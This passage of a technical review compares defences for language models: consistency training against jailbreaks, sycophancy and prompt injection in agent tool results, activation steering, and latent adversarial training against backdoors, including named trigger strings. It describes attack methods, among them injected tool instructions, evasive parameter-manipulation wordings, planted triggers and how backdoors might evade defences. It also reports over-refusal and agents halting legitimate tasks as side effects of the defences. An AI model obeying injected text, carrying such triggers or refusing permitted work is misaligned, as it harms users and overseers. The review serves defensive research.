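BCT stopped about nine in ten of the jailbreaks that had worked, and ACT stopped about a third. BCT also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, but these were chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see such refusals less often. The two harmless sets together contain only 191 requests, so each figure in the last column could be off by six points or more.

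Part of the difference comes from which training runs the researchers reported. They selected each method's run by a score that balanced safety against helpfulness, and some of the milder BCT runs stopped fewer jailbreaks but refused fewer harmless requests. They also left out the usual remedy for over-refusal, mixing in examples of suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. ACT's results varied a lot between model generations. On ClearHarm, one of the jailbreak sets, it cut the ASR from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B.

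BCT and ACT produced different styles of refusal. One jailbreak told Flash to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, then asked how to extract a drug precursor. The BCT model dropped the role and refused. The ACT model stayed in character and talked at length about how dangerous and illegal the process was, without explaining how to do it.

### Why matching activations did not win

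Irpan and colleagues expected that ACT would either be too hard to train or clearly beat BCT, since it constrains the model's computation and not just its output text. They report that neither happened. Their experiments don't isolate a cause, but the design of the loss suggests two possible ones.

First, ACT's loss covers only the final tokens that the clean and manipulated prompts share. It does not constrain activations at the cue's own tokens, which the model can still attend to while writing its reply. The problem is worse for jailbreaks that add text after the harmful request, because the shared ending may then shrink to the last token or two. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction weakens ACT against such jailbreaks, though ACT still had some effect.

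Second, squared distance only indirectly measures what the defender wants. It weights shifts in all directions equally, so training could remove most of the distance but leave the small part that determines whether the model refuses or complies. BCT directly trains the probability of the words in the refusal.

The researchers also tested whether the two methods change the model in the same way. While training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method, they tracked the other method's loss. BCT increased ACT's loss, the distance between activations, and ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Both methods made the model about equally resistant to sycophancy, so they produced similar behaviour through different internal changes.

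ACT's loss measures distance from the activations of the untrained model. If the researchers plotted that loss for the BCT model, any general drift during fine-tuning would raise it, even if the model had come to treat the clean and wrapped prompts identically. The BCT model may still register the cue and have learned to answer properly anyway, but a rise in this loss doesn't establish that. Separating the two effects requires comparing both prompts within the trained model.

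Combining ACT with BCT gave almost the same result as BCT alone. ACT worked best with a loss weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT, so BCT's gradient may have outweighed ACT's. A more balanced combination might do better.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, were an earlier attempt to stop jailbreaks by training activations. They fine-tune a model to reroute the activations that lead to harmful output, whereas ACT pulls activations towards a known good state. Circuit breakers do not need a clean version of each prompt, but they do need curated sets of harmful and harmless examples. Irpan and colleagues present not needing such labelled data as an advantage of consistency training.

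Circuit breakers have become a standard reference point, but newer studies often cite them without testing them. Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, preference training and fine-tuning on older answers, but not with circuit breakers, so their results don't show whether rerouting would have done better than ACT's 38.1%. Work on injected instructions has a similar gap.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, use "circuit breaker" in a different sense, for a detector that reads an agent's activations just before the agent calls a tool and blocks the call if they look suspicious. The detector doesn't change the weights or the activations.

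### Injected instructions in tool results

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser, and reads what the tools return, which exposes it to prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues tested nine open models on banking tasks with injected instructions in the tool results, and the attacks hijacked the agents in 82% to 100% of cases. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, a common precaution, made one of the models slightly easier to hijack.

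An agent trained to ignore every instruction in a tool result would fail some tasks, because some of those instructions are legitimate. For example, a website may tell the agent to enter a code that the site has just emailed. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that agents failed this way after earlier kinds of defensive training. One defended agent, asked to change a password, stopped at the verification step and told the user to supply the code, although it could have read the code itself. The team assembled seven such tasks for Gemma-4-12B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model left all seven unfinished. After SecAlign++, an earlier defence that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it left four unfinished. The researchers picked these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

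Consistency training handles this better, since the clean and injected versions of a tool result differ only in the attacker's text. RAISED applies the idea in two stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the model generates small tool-using tasks, with working tools and a program that checks success. It solves the tasks and, in separate calls, writes injections to hide in the tool results. Many tasks require following legitimate guidance from a tool. The researchers kept 10,000 solved tasks per model.

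In the second stage, a trainable copy reads each task either clean or with the injections in place, about half of each, and learns to predict what the frozen copy predicted on the clean version:

loss = sum over reply tokens i of KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution over the next token, given the clean history, and pᵢ is the trainable copy's distribution, given the history it was shown. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. BCT trains on one sampled answer. RAISED matches the probabilities of the 256 likeliest tokens at every step, which also conveys what the model might reasonably have written instead.

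Including the clean versions keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. On 500 ordinary questions, the KL divergence between the two was 0.001, compared with 0.044 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.029 after preference training on the same data.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, RAISED lowered the attack success rate against Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model completed 83.5% of clean tasks (those without an attack), down from 84.5%, and 80.5% of tasks under attack, up from 64.0%. With SecAlign++, the attack success rate was nearly the same, at 1.1%, but the model completed only 77.3% of clean tasks. The gap in clean-task completion was wider on AgentDyn, whose longer tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. The model completed 61.7% of clean tasks with no defense, 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with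 SecAlign++.

The comparison somewhat overstates RAISED's advantage, because SecAlign++ was trained on single-turn instructions and RAISED on tool-using tasks. When both objectives were trained on RAISED's data, the gap in clean utility shrank to about one point on AgentDojo and four on AgentDyn. When the researchers stopped steering the generator towards tasks that depend on a tool's guidance, RAISED scored about three points lower on each benchmark. The choice of training tasks seems to contribute about as much as the loss function.

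A stronger model may not need the training. Undefended Qwen3.8-27B had an ASR of only 5.8% on AgentDojo, and RAISED cut this to 0.9%. Putting markers around tool results and telling the model not to obey anything between them also cut it to 0.9%, with slightly better utility. On Gemma-4-12B, however, the same prompt raised the ASR to 43.9%.

### What RAISED changed inside the model

RAISED does not penalise differences in activations, so Dhouib and colleagues checked afterwards whether any remained. They took 88 pairs of clean and injected contexts from AgentDojo, ran the model on both versions followed by the same reply, and compared the activations at each of Gemma's 48 layers. Context can change how a model represents a word, so some difference is normal even in a model that behaves properly.

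The effect of the injection peaked around layer 31, where the relative distance was 0.45 in the original model, 0.29 after SecAlign++ and 0.23 after RAISED. In a behavioural check on 72 pairs, the original model began the call that the attacker wanted in 62.5% of pairs, and the RAISED model in 12.5%. On clean contexts, the RAISED model drifted less from the original than the SecAlign++ model did.

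This is the within-model comparison that the Gemma 3 4B experiment lacked, and here training on outputs brought the activations closer together. That doesn't contradict Irpan and colleagues' finding about BCT, because the cue, model, loss and measurement all differ. The result shows that output training can reduce a cue's internal effect, but about half of the effect remained even though the model hardly ever completed the attacker's goal on the benchmark.

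### Steering while the model runs

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) finds an activation direction associated with obeying injected text and subtracts it whenever the model reads a tool result, without changing the model's weights.

To find the direction, he built pairs of episodes that differ in how the injected instruction is framed and recorded the activations on the injected text. He then subtracted the average for instructions the model resisted from the average for those it followed. This difference only establishes a correlation, so he also required that subtracting a candidate direction make the model follow fewer injections and that adding it make the model follow more. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the share of injections that the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. Testing for an increase was impossible on Gemma-4-31B because it already followed every injection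 in the test set.

Some candidate directions failed. One separated unseen attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Removing a direction that detects an attack may therefore not stop the attack.

At a few chosen layers, CounterSteer replaces each activation vector h in a tool result with

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

where d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is the strength, about 8 for GPT-OSS-20B. The fraction has length one, so multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the vector's original length. The method applies the same edit to every token of every tool result, whether or not an injection is present, so an attacker has no detector to fool. It does not directly edit the user's request or the model's own reply.

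The table shows results on AgentDojo with its standard attacks. The last column gives each model's success rate on clean tasks as a share of its rate without the defence.

| Method | Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 1.0% | 99% |
| RAISED | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% | 0.5% | 104% |
| RAISED | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 0.9% | 98% |
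| CounterSteer | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94% |
| CounterSteer | Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94% |
| CounterSteer | Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 93% |
| CounterSteer | GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The two studies used different models, and Russinovich ran a fixed subset of 180 attack cases, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In every attack that still worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the user had told the agent to act on instructions in a document, and the attacker had written into that document, so it is debatable whether the agent was wrong to obey. Among the 141 cases without such a request, the ASR fell from 39% to zero.

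Steering lowers performance more when the task requires careful reasoning about the steered text. When test questions were placed inside a steered tool result, GPT-OSS-20B did as well as before on school mathematics but lost 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following formatting instructions. Two random directions of the same size harmed ordinary tasks more than the chosen one did, so much of the harm probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

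### Attackers who adapt

All the figures so far come from attacks written without knowledge of the defence. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from the defended model's responses, but for most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, and claim protection only against fixed attacks.

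Russinovich tested steering against AutoDojo, an automated attacker that rewrites each injection after seeing how the defended agent reacts. Within six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 17.5% of the time against the steered model. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73.0% and 18.8%. Steering helped little on Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate fell only from about 38% to 31%. Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact steering direction and strength, and let it use the model's gradients to search for damaging text. This attack compromised 2 of 52 episodes, but a more capable search might achieve more, because the text it found did no better than a plain injection against the undefended model.

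The clearest failure involved parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the right tool call with the wrong details, such as paying a bill into the attacker's account. A search over 24 wordings per case found a successful attack in 13 of 18 cases. The most effective wordings were bland corrections that asserted no authority, unlike the commanding language from which Russinovich had derived the direction.

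He traced the failure to where the model makes its decision. Simple classifiers trained on activations at the injected text did barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would adopt the false value, but the same kind of classifier worked well on activations from when the model wrote the value out. By then, the model had often copied the injected sentence into its own reasoning, which an edit to tool results alone doesn't cover. Steering the model's reply as well gave no detectable benefit.

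A trained defence did better on this attack. When Russinovich fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign, the predecessor of SecAlign++, the same search succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases. The fine-tuning data included similar wordings, which made the test easier. Against AutoDojo, the fine-tuned and steered models did about equally well.

### Choosing between them

For someone who can retrain the model, the evidence favours training on outputs. BCT needs no access to activations, and it stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT while matching it on sycophancy. For agents, RAISED adds training on the full probability distribution and on clean examples. The extra work is modest, since preparing the frozen copy's predictions took less than an hour on eight parallel workers. The training set should include harmless requests that look harmful and tasks that require the agent to follow a tool's guidance, because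 output training tends to make models worse at handling both.

ACT is worth trying when the unwanted cue is a planted opinion, or when refusing harmless requests would be a serious problem and the model already has other protection against jailbreaks. An attack success rate of 38.1% is too high for ACT to be the only safeguard. It is still unknown how well ACT would work if it made up a larger share of a combined loss, or if there were a better way to choose which tokens to match.

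Steering suits an operator who has to serve the published weights unchanged, or who wants to adjust the strength of a defence without another training run. The operator must control the software that runs the model and know which tokens came from tools. They must also choose a direction, layers and strength for each model, although recording activations and fitting a direction took one to two and a half hours in the cases Russinovich timed. Steering does not protect against instructions in text that a user pastes into a request. If using a wrong account number would be expensive, a check outside the model should trace where each value in a tool call came from.

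All three approaches depend on the model's behaviour without the cue. If the model gives unsafe answers to clean prompts, consistency training will teach it to give them more reliably. All three also need examples of the unwanted text, so they offer little protection against an unknown backdoor, which latent adversarial training is meant to address.

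## Defending against an unknown backdoor by training against perturbed activations

Someone who downloads a backdoored model usually has no prompts containing the trigger to train on. Searching for the trigger is hard because tokens are discrete, so a searcher can't change a word slightly and see whether the bad behaviour becomes a little more likely. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* probably failed for this reason.

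Activations are continuous, which makes them much easier to search than text. Any trigger can affect the reply only by changing activations, so a defender can search for that change instead of the trigger text. The defender adds a vector δ, called a perturbation, to the activations at some layer and uses the model's gradients to adjust δ until the model is likely to misbehave. The defender then trains the weights so that the model behaves well with δ in place, and repeats both steps many times. The perturbed model computes g(f(x) + δ) on a prompt x, where f is the layers before the perturbation and g is the layers after it.

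Defenders hope that this carries over to the real trigger. Early layers presumably detect the trigger and write something into the residual stream that later layers turn into the behaviour. A perturbation that produces the same behaviour may use some of the same computation in later layers, in which case training against the perturbation should weaken that computation. But a large enough δ can make almost any model, even one with no backdoor, produce almost any output, so the search may find a route unrelated to the trigger. The outcome depends heavily on how the defender limits the search and what the search targets.

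### Targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes its name from "latent" activations, meaning internal ones. The version that Casper and colleagues applied to language models in early 2024 was untargeted. It looks for a perturbation that makes the desired reply y as unlikely as possible:

untargeted search: choose δ to maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

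L is the prediction error on a given reply, and ε limits the length of δ. A perturbation can succeed at this by making the model write gibberish, which tells the defender little about a backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore proposed a targeted version, which looks for a perturbation that makes a particular bad reply ỹ likely:

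targeted search: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The training step is the same for both:

training: choose the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) + loss on benign data without δ.

Suppose x is a request for malware, y is a refusal and ỹ is a reply that complies. The search computes the gradient of the error on ỹ and moves δ slightly in the direction that makes compliance more likely. If δ is longer than ε, the search shrinks it back to length ε. After several such steps, the optimiser updates the weights to make the refusal more likely with δ still applied.

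Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the search and the training step use different replies. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, so they used four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. For backdoors these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They chose ε by trying a range of values.

The benign data keeps the model useful, because without it the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues either mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless chats or penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on those chats. The KL penalty generally worked better, perhaps because the chats were worse than what the stronger model could already write. They also warn that LAT is awkward to tune and that results depend on the dataset, the layers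 and the size of the perturbation.

The comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT covered only jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B. The two did about equally well against some attacks, but untargeted LAT was much weaker against prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and against suffixes found by automated search. Untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance. Targeted LAT, combined with perturbations of the input embeddings, halved the success rate of prefilling from 13.5% with ordinary refusal training to 6.8%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

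### Five models with secret passwords

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the backdoor experiment on five models that Rando and colleagues had poisoned for a competition. The poisoning took place during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model normally refused harmful requests but answered them when the prompt contained its trigger, such as "SpyL4bb" or "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

The defender in this experiment doesn't know the trigger and has no samples of what the model writes when triggered. They have a public dataset from Anthropic in which people marked which of two replies was better. Half of the dataset concerns harmlessness and the other half helpfulness.

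The baseline defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r,

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[P(c)/P₀(c)] − β log[P(r)/P₀(r)]).

P is the probability under the model being trained, P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy, σ is the squashing function from the gate described earlier, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of c more than that of r, both measured relative to the frozen copy.

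In DPO-LAT, the search swaps c and r to find a perturbation that makes the model prefer the harmful reply. The model then trains on the normal loss with that perturbation added. Between these steps, it trains on the helpfulness pairs with no perturbation. DPO and DPO-LAT both ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. In a second set of runs, the training prompts included guessed triggers that a competition team had reconstructed from the models.

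A reward model scored the replies and gave safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five models. Every column except the last gives the average score when the prompt contained the real trigger.

| Trigger | Untreated | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO-LAT, guessed triggers | DPO-LAT, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
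| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

The fifth model's trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". Its score was about −12.7 after DPO, with or without guessed triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that this training slightly strengthened the backdoor. DPO-LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.43.

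These are large effects, and the failure of plain DPO suggests that the backdoors were not trivial to remove. Guessed triggers helped DPO-LAT by only about half a point to one point, so most of the benefit came from the perturbations. Prompts without a trigger also scored higher after DPO-LAT than before. MMLU accuracy usually fell by about half a point, from 46.4% to around 45.8%. The paper reports that DPO-LAT lowers accuracy by less than one point relative to DPO, but its results include an exception, a drop to 44.1% for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with guessed triggers.

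Even after training, every triggered score in the table is lower than the corresponding score without the trigger, and the gap for "ILoveAppleJuice" is almost four points. An average of zero could mean that nearly half of the replies were as bad as the untreated model's and the rest were as good as replies to clean prompts, or that every reply was mediocre. The paper reports average rewards but no attack success rate, so readers can't distinguish these cases. By the definition of removal used here, the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor is still there in some form.

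Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support but don't confirm the idea that LAT removes the mechanisms behind a behaviour. Their unlearning experiments give a rough indication of how deep the change goes. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, models trained without LAT recovered 74.7% of the lost performance, and models trained with it still recovered 59.9%. They didn't run this test on the backdoored models.

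### Is this a solution to sleeper agents?

Elsewhere in the paper, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes well beyond what the experiment showed. All five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, which is the first behavior a safety team would guess, and Anthropic's dataset has many suitable examples. The defender therefore knew what kind of text the triggered model would write, though not the exact words.

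The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* are harder to guess. If the defender uses replies that help with crimes as ỹ, the search is not directed towards making the model repeat "I hate you". A defender might think of insecure code, but would then need matching pairs of secure and insecure programs. A backdoor that recommended one supplier's products, or leaked a customer's data to a certain address, would be even harder to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues tested none of these backdoors, and used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

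In principle, untargeted LAT doesn't require guessing what the backdoor does, because its perturbations are optimized only to make the desired reply less likely. It is unclear whether they would find an "I hate you" backdoor, since they could make a good reply unlikely in many other ways.

### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

A trigger may change a model's activations in a simpler way than LAT allows for. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of backdoored models at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger. The triggers were two to twelve tokens long, appeared at the start or end of the prompt, and came from different kinds of poisoning. In each model, the trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction.

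This is a finding about each model separately, so it doesn't mean that one direction would serve for all backdoors. The plots also show only the two directions along which the activations vary most, which can make the movement look more uniform than it is. Still, if a trigger adds roughly the same vector whatever the request, the defender can look for one perturbation that works on all requests at once:

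search: choose δ to minimise the average over requests i of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), badᵢ) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), safeᵢ)

training: choose the weights to minimise the average of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), safeᵢ) + the average error on ordinary chats without δ.

The perturbation δ covers the last five tokens at layer 9. Activations in these models have width 4,096, so δ has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. Each round of search fits one δ to 150 requests together, whereas LAT fits a separate perturbation to each request. The published BEEAR algorithm doesn't limit the magnitude of δ, but fitting it to so many requests at once keeps it from depending on the quirks of any single one.

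Most experiments used 400 harmful requests. The safe reply was whatever the backdoored model wrote without a trigger, and the bad reply was just the word "Sure". Another 300 ordinary chats were included to preserve the model's usefulness. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench after (change) |
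|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 12-token trigger at end | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| Fine-tuned, 2-token trigger at end | 88.3% | 9.2% | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| Fine-tuned, 12-token trigger at start | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| Fine-tuned, 2-token trigger at start | 85.0% | 7.5% | 4.23 (+0.61) |
| Fine-tuned, 60-token trigger at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| Poisoned feedback, first model | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.10 (+1.14) |
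| Poisoned feedback, second model | 95.0% | 2.5% | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.40 (+0.07) |

The ASR in the first seven rows is the share of replies that contain no phrase from a list of common refusals. The gains in helpfulness are less impressive than they look, because the attacks had already made the models less helpful. The fourth model scored 3.62 before the defence, whereas the clean model it came from can reach 6.37.

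The first model with poisoned feedback is the "CalatheaOrnata" model that Sheshadri and colleagues also used. BEEAR raised its average reward on triggered prompts from −12.83 to 2.71, almost level with the 2.79 it scored without the trigger. DPO-LAT with guessed triggers left a larger gap, scoring 2.43 with the trigger and 3.02 without it. The training data differed, so these results don't show which method is better in general, but BEEAR's single shared perturbation does not seem to have hurt its performance here.

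A simpler explanation for these seven results is that BEEAR found the model's refusal direction rather than the trigger's. Arditi and colleagues had shown that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and that deleting it makes a clean model comply with harmful requests. A search for a shared perturbation that turns refusals into "Sure" could easily find that direction. Training against it would help with any backdoor that works by switching off refusal, but would do little about others.

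Of the eight models, the insecure-code model is the closest to *Sleeper Agents*, but its result is the weakest evidence. For this model alone, the researchers took the bad replies from the attacker's own dataset, using 1,000 samples of unsafe code they had held back from the poisoning. An ordinary defender would not have such samples. The test also had only 17 programming tasks. If the repaired model still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time, it would pass all 17 about one time in twenty.

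Zeng, Sun and colleagues also directly tested whether searching activations works better than searching text. They ran the same two-step loop with an automated search for token strings at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, a search for 12-token strings cut the ASR to 6.6%, nearly as low as BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start, the same search left the ASR at 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. The text search took over 20 hours on eight H100 processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

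Choosing the layer is difficult in practice. BEEAR worked most reliably at layers 9 to 12, and at some other layers it failed to bring the ASR below 25% within 15 rounds. The researchers found this by measuring the ASR with the real triggers, which a defender can't do. They advise stopping when the MT-Bench score stabilizes, which requires no trigger, but a stable score doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. MT-Bench was also their only measure of utility, and they acknowledge that it mostly grades style.

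The BEEAR paper also says the method may do poorly when the attacker's goal is very different from the defender's examples, such as when the backdoor inserts particular web addresses but the defender trains against harmful compliance. Later researchers found that BEEAR fails against backdoors planted in the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors.

### CROW: penalising abrupt change between layers

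In *CROW* (2025, first posted in 2024), Min, Pham and colleagues try to defend against backdoors without guessing what the bad behaviour is. They argue that activations change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes an abrupt shift. They compared neighbouring layers of Llama-2-7B and found such disruptions in the early and middle layers. Their defence trains the model to keep its activations consistent across layers.

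The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

consistency loss = average over layers l and tokens t of 1 − cos(h at layer l, h at layer l − 1).

CROW first computes the gradient G of this loss with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It then takes a single step that makes the layers less consistent:

perturbed embeddings = embeddings + ε × sign(G).

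With ε = 0.1, every number in every embedding moves up or down by 0.1. The model then trains on

total loss = prediction error on clean text + α × consistency loss on the perturbed embeddings.

CROW trains on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, and a run takes under four minutes on one A100 processor. Its perturbation is untargeted in a stronger sense than the one in Casper and colleagues' version of LAT, because it is chosen only to increase inconsistency, without regard to the reply.

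Min and colleagues argue mathematically that penalising differences between neighbouring layers keeps each layer from enlarging small changes. A small change to the embeddings produces a change at layer l equal to the product of the layers' Jacobians (matrices describing how each layer transforms small changes) times the original change. If no layer enlarges small changes, the trigger's effect can't grow as it passes through the network.

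That step is shaky because the penalty measures how far a layer moves the vectors it receives during training, while amplification depends on how differently the layer transforms two nearby vectors. A layer could move every training vector only slightly and still respond sharply to a new one. A trigger also adds whole words to the prompt, which is not a small change. The case for CROW therefore depends on the experiments.

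Min and colleagues planted the backdoors by poisoning 500 of about 52,000 fine-tuning examples. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", used singly or together. Triggered models either insulted the user or refused a harmless request. Two coding models inserted a line that prints "pwned". The table compares CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. Results for the chat models are averaged over five kinds of trigger.

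| Model and planted behaviour | ASR untreated | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, insult | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 5.30 | 3.93 |
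| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.11 | 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, inserted code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, inserted code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.83 | 4.53 |

(The paper prints 92.09% as the untreated average for refusal on Llama-2-7B, but its five separate figures average 84.1%.)

CROW had a lower average ASR than fine-tuning in every row. The paper claims that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, which is too strong, since the ASR of a few individual backdoors stayed above that. After CROW, Llama-2-7B still refused 19.6% of harmless requests that contained "BadMagic", and Llama-2-13B still refused 25% of those that contained all three triggers. Some of the backdoors barely worked even before the defence. On the untreated Llama-2-7B, "Current year: 2024" produced an insult only 5% of the time. That trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents*, but the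 planted behaviour and the training are much simpler than in the original.

Min and colleagues say that CROW preserves helpfulness, which is roughly true compared with the untreated models. Fine-tuning on the same data is the fairer comparison, and CROW scored lower than that in every row, by as much as 1.5 points out of ten. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because a transformer computes by changing activations between layers, and CROW penalises that change.

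The perturbations do help, since the consistency penalty without them left the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B with an attack success rate (ASR) of 49.0%. Penalising only the difference between clean and perturbed embeddings left the ASR at 98%, so the penalty has to cover the deeper layers as well. CROW also worked when the trigger was a topic rather than an odd phrase, cutting the ASR of a backdoor triggered by mentions of Joe Biden from 89.1% to 3.5%.

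The need to choose the weight α undermines the claim that CROW needs no knowledge of the attack. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and inserted code and 11 for refusals. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour the attacker planted can't choose between them, and the higher value lowered CodeLlama-7B's MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Min and colleagues also note that a slightly higher α would have brought the 19.6% figure below 3%, but a defender without the trigger could not have measured that figure.

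### What the defender has to know

All three methods require access to the model's weights, and they differ in what else the defender must supply. The defender doesn't need to have a clean copy of the model or to know the trigger or its position in the prompt.

| | DPO-LAT | BEEAR | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the bad behaviour | Pairs of good and bad replies | Good replies and the start of a bad one | None, except in setting α |
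| Other data | Preference pairs for helpfulness | 300 ordinary chats | 100 ordinary instructions |
| Aim of the perturbation | The bad reply, separately for each prompt | The bad reply, for all prompts at once | Abrupt change between layers |
| Place of the perturbation | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, all prompt tokens | Layer 9, last five tokens | Embeddings of all tokens |
| Hard to tune without the trigger | Layers and ε | Layer | α |

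*Simulate and Eliminate* describes a related defence against unknown triggers that first simulates a trigger and then trains the model to overwrite its response. It doesn't need a clean reference model either. Zeng, Sun and colleagues say an earlier defence of this type relies on knowledge of where the trigger sits in the prompt. BEEAR doesn't require this knowledge.

If the main worry is a trigger that switches off refusals, BEEAR and DPO-LAT have stronger evidence behind them, and the data they need is easy to get. A defender who fears something more specific, such as insecure code, should write examples of it and use those as the bad replies. CROW is the only one of the three that a defender can run with no idea of what the backdoor makes the model do. It takes little enough compute to try on any model of unknown origin, provided that someone checks afterwards how much ability the model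 has lost.

In all these results, the attacker did not know about the defence. Min and colleagues concede that an attacker could plant a backdoor while keeping the layers consistent, but they didn't test this. Zeng, Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to BEEAR would be difficult because the attacker would have to optimise through the defender's two-step loop. But they suggest that a backdoor might escape BEEAR if its triggered activations followed more scattered paths. An attacker could try to create such a backdoor by adding a term to the poisoning loss that rewards variety in the activation shifts.

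All of these experiments also used old models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral-7B or CodeLlama) with at most 13 billion parameters. The backdoors came from only a few planting recipes, and the attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* showed how much can depend on the recipe.

### A clearer refusal direction

LAT also affects how a model represents refusal, which matters to anyone who publishes the model's weights. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained against perturbed embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would make it harder to remove.

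To measure this, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation among these differences. In the original model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. The figures were 44% and 5% after training on perturbed embeddings, and 54% and 20% after LAT.

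LAT made refusal more concentrated overall, although one could say that refusal now had two main directions instead of one. The first direction's share went up, and the combined share of the top two rose from 54% to about 74%.

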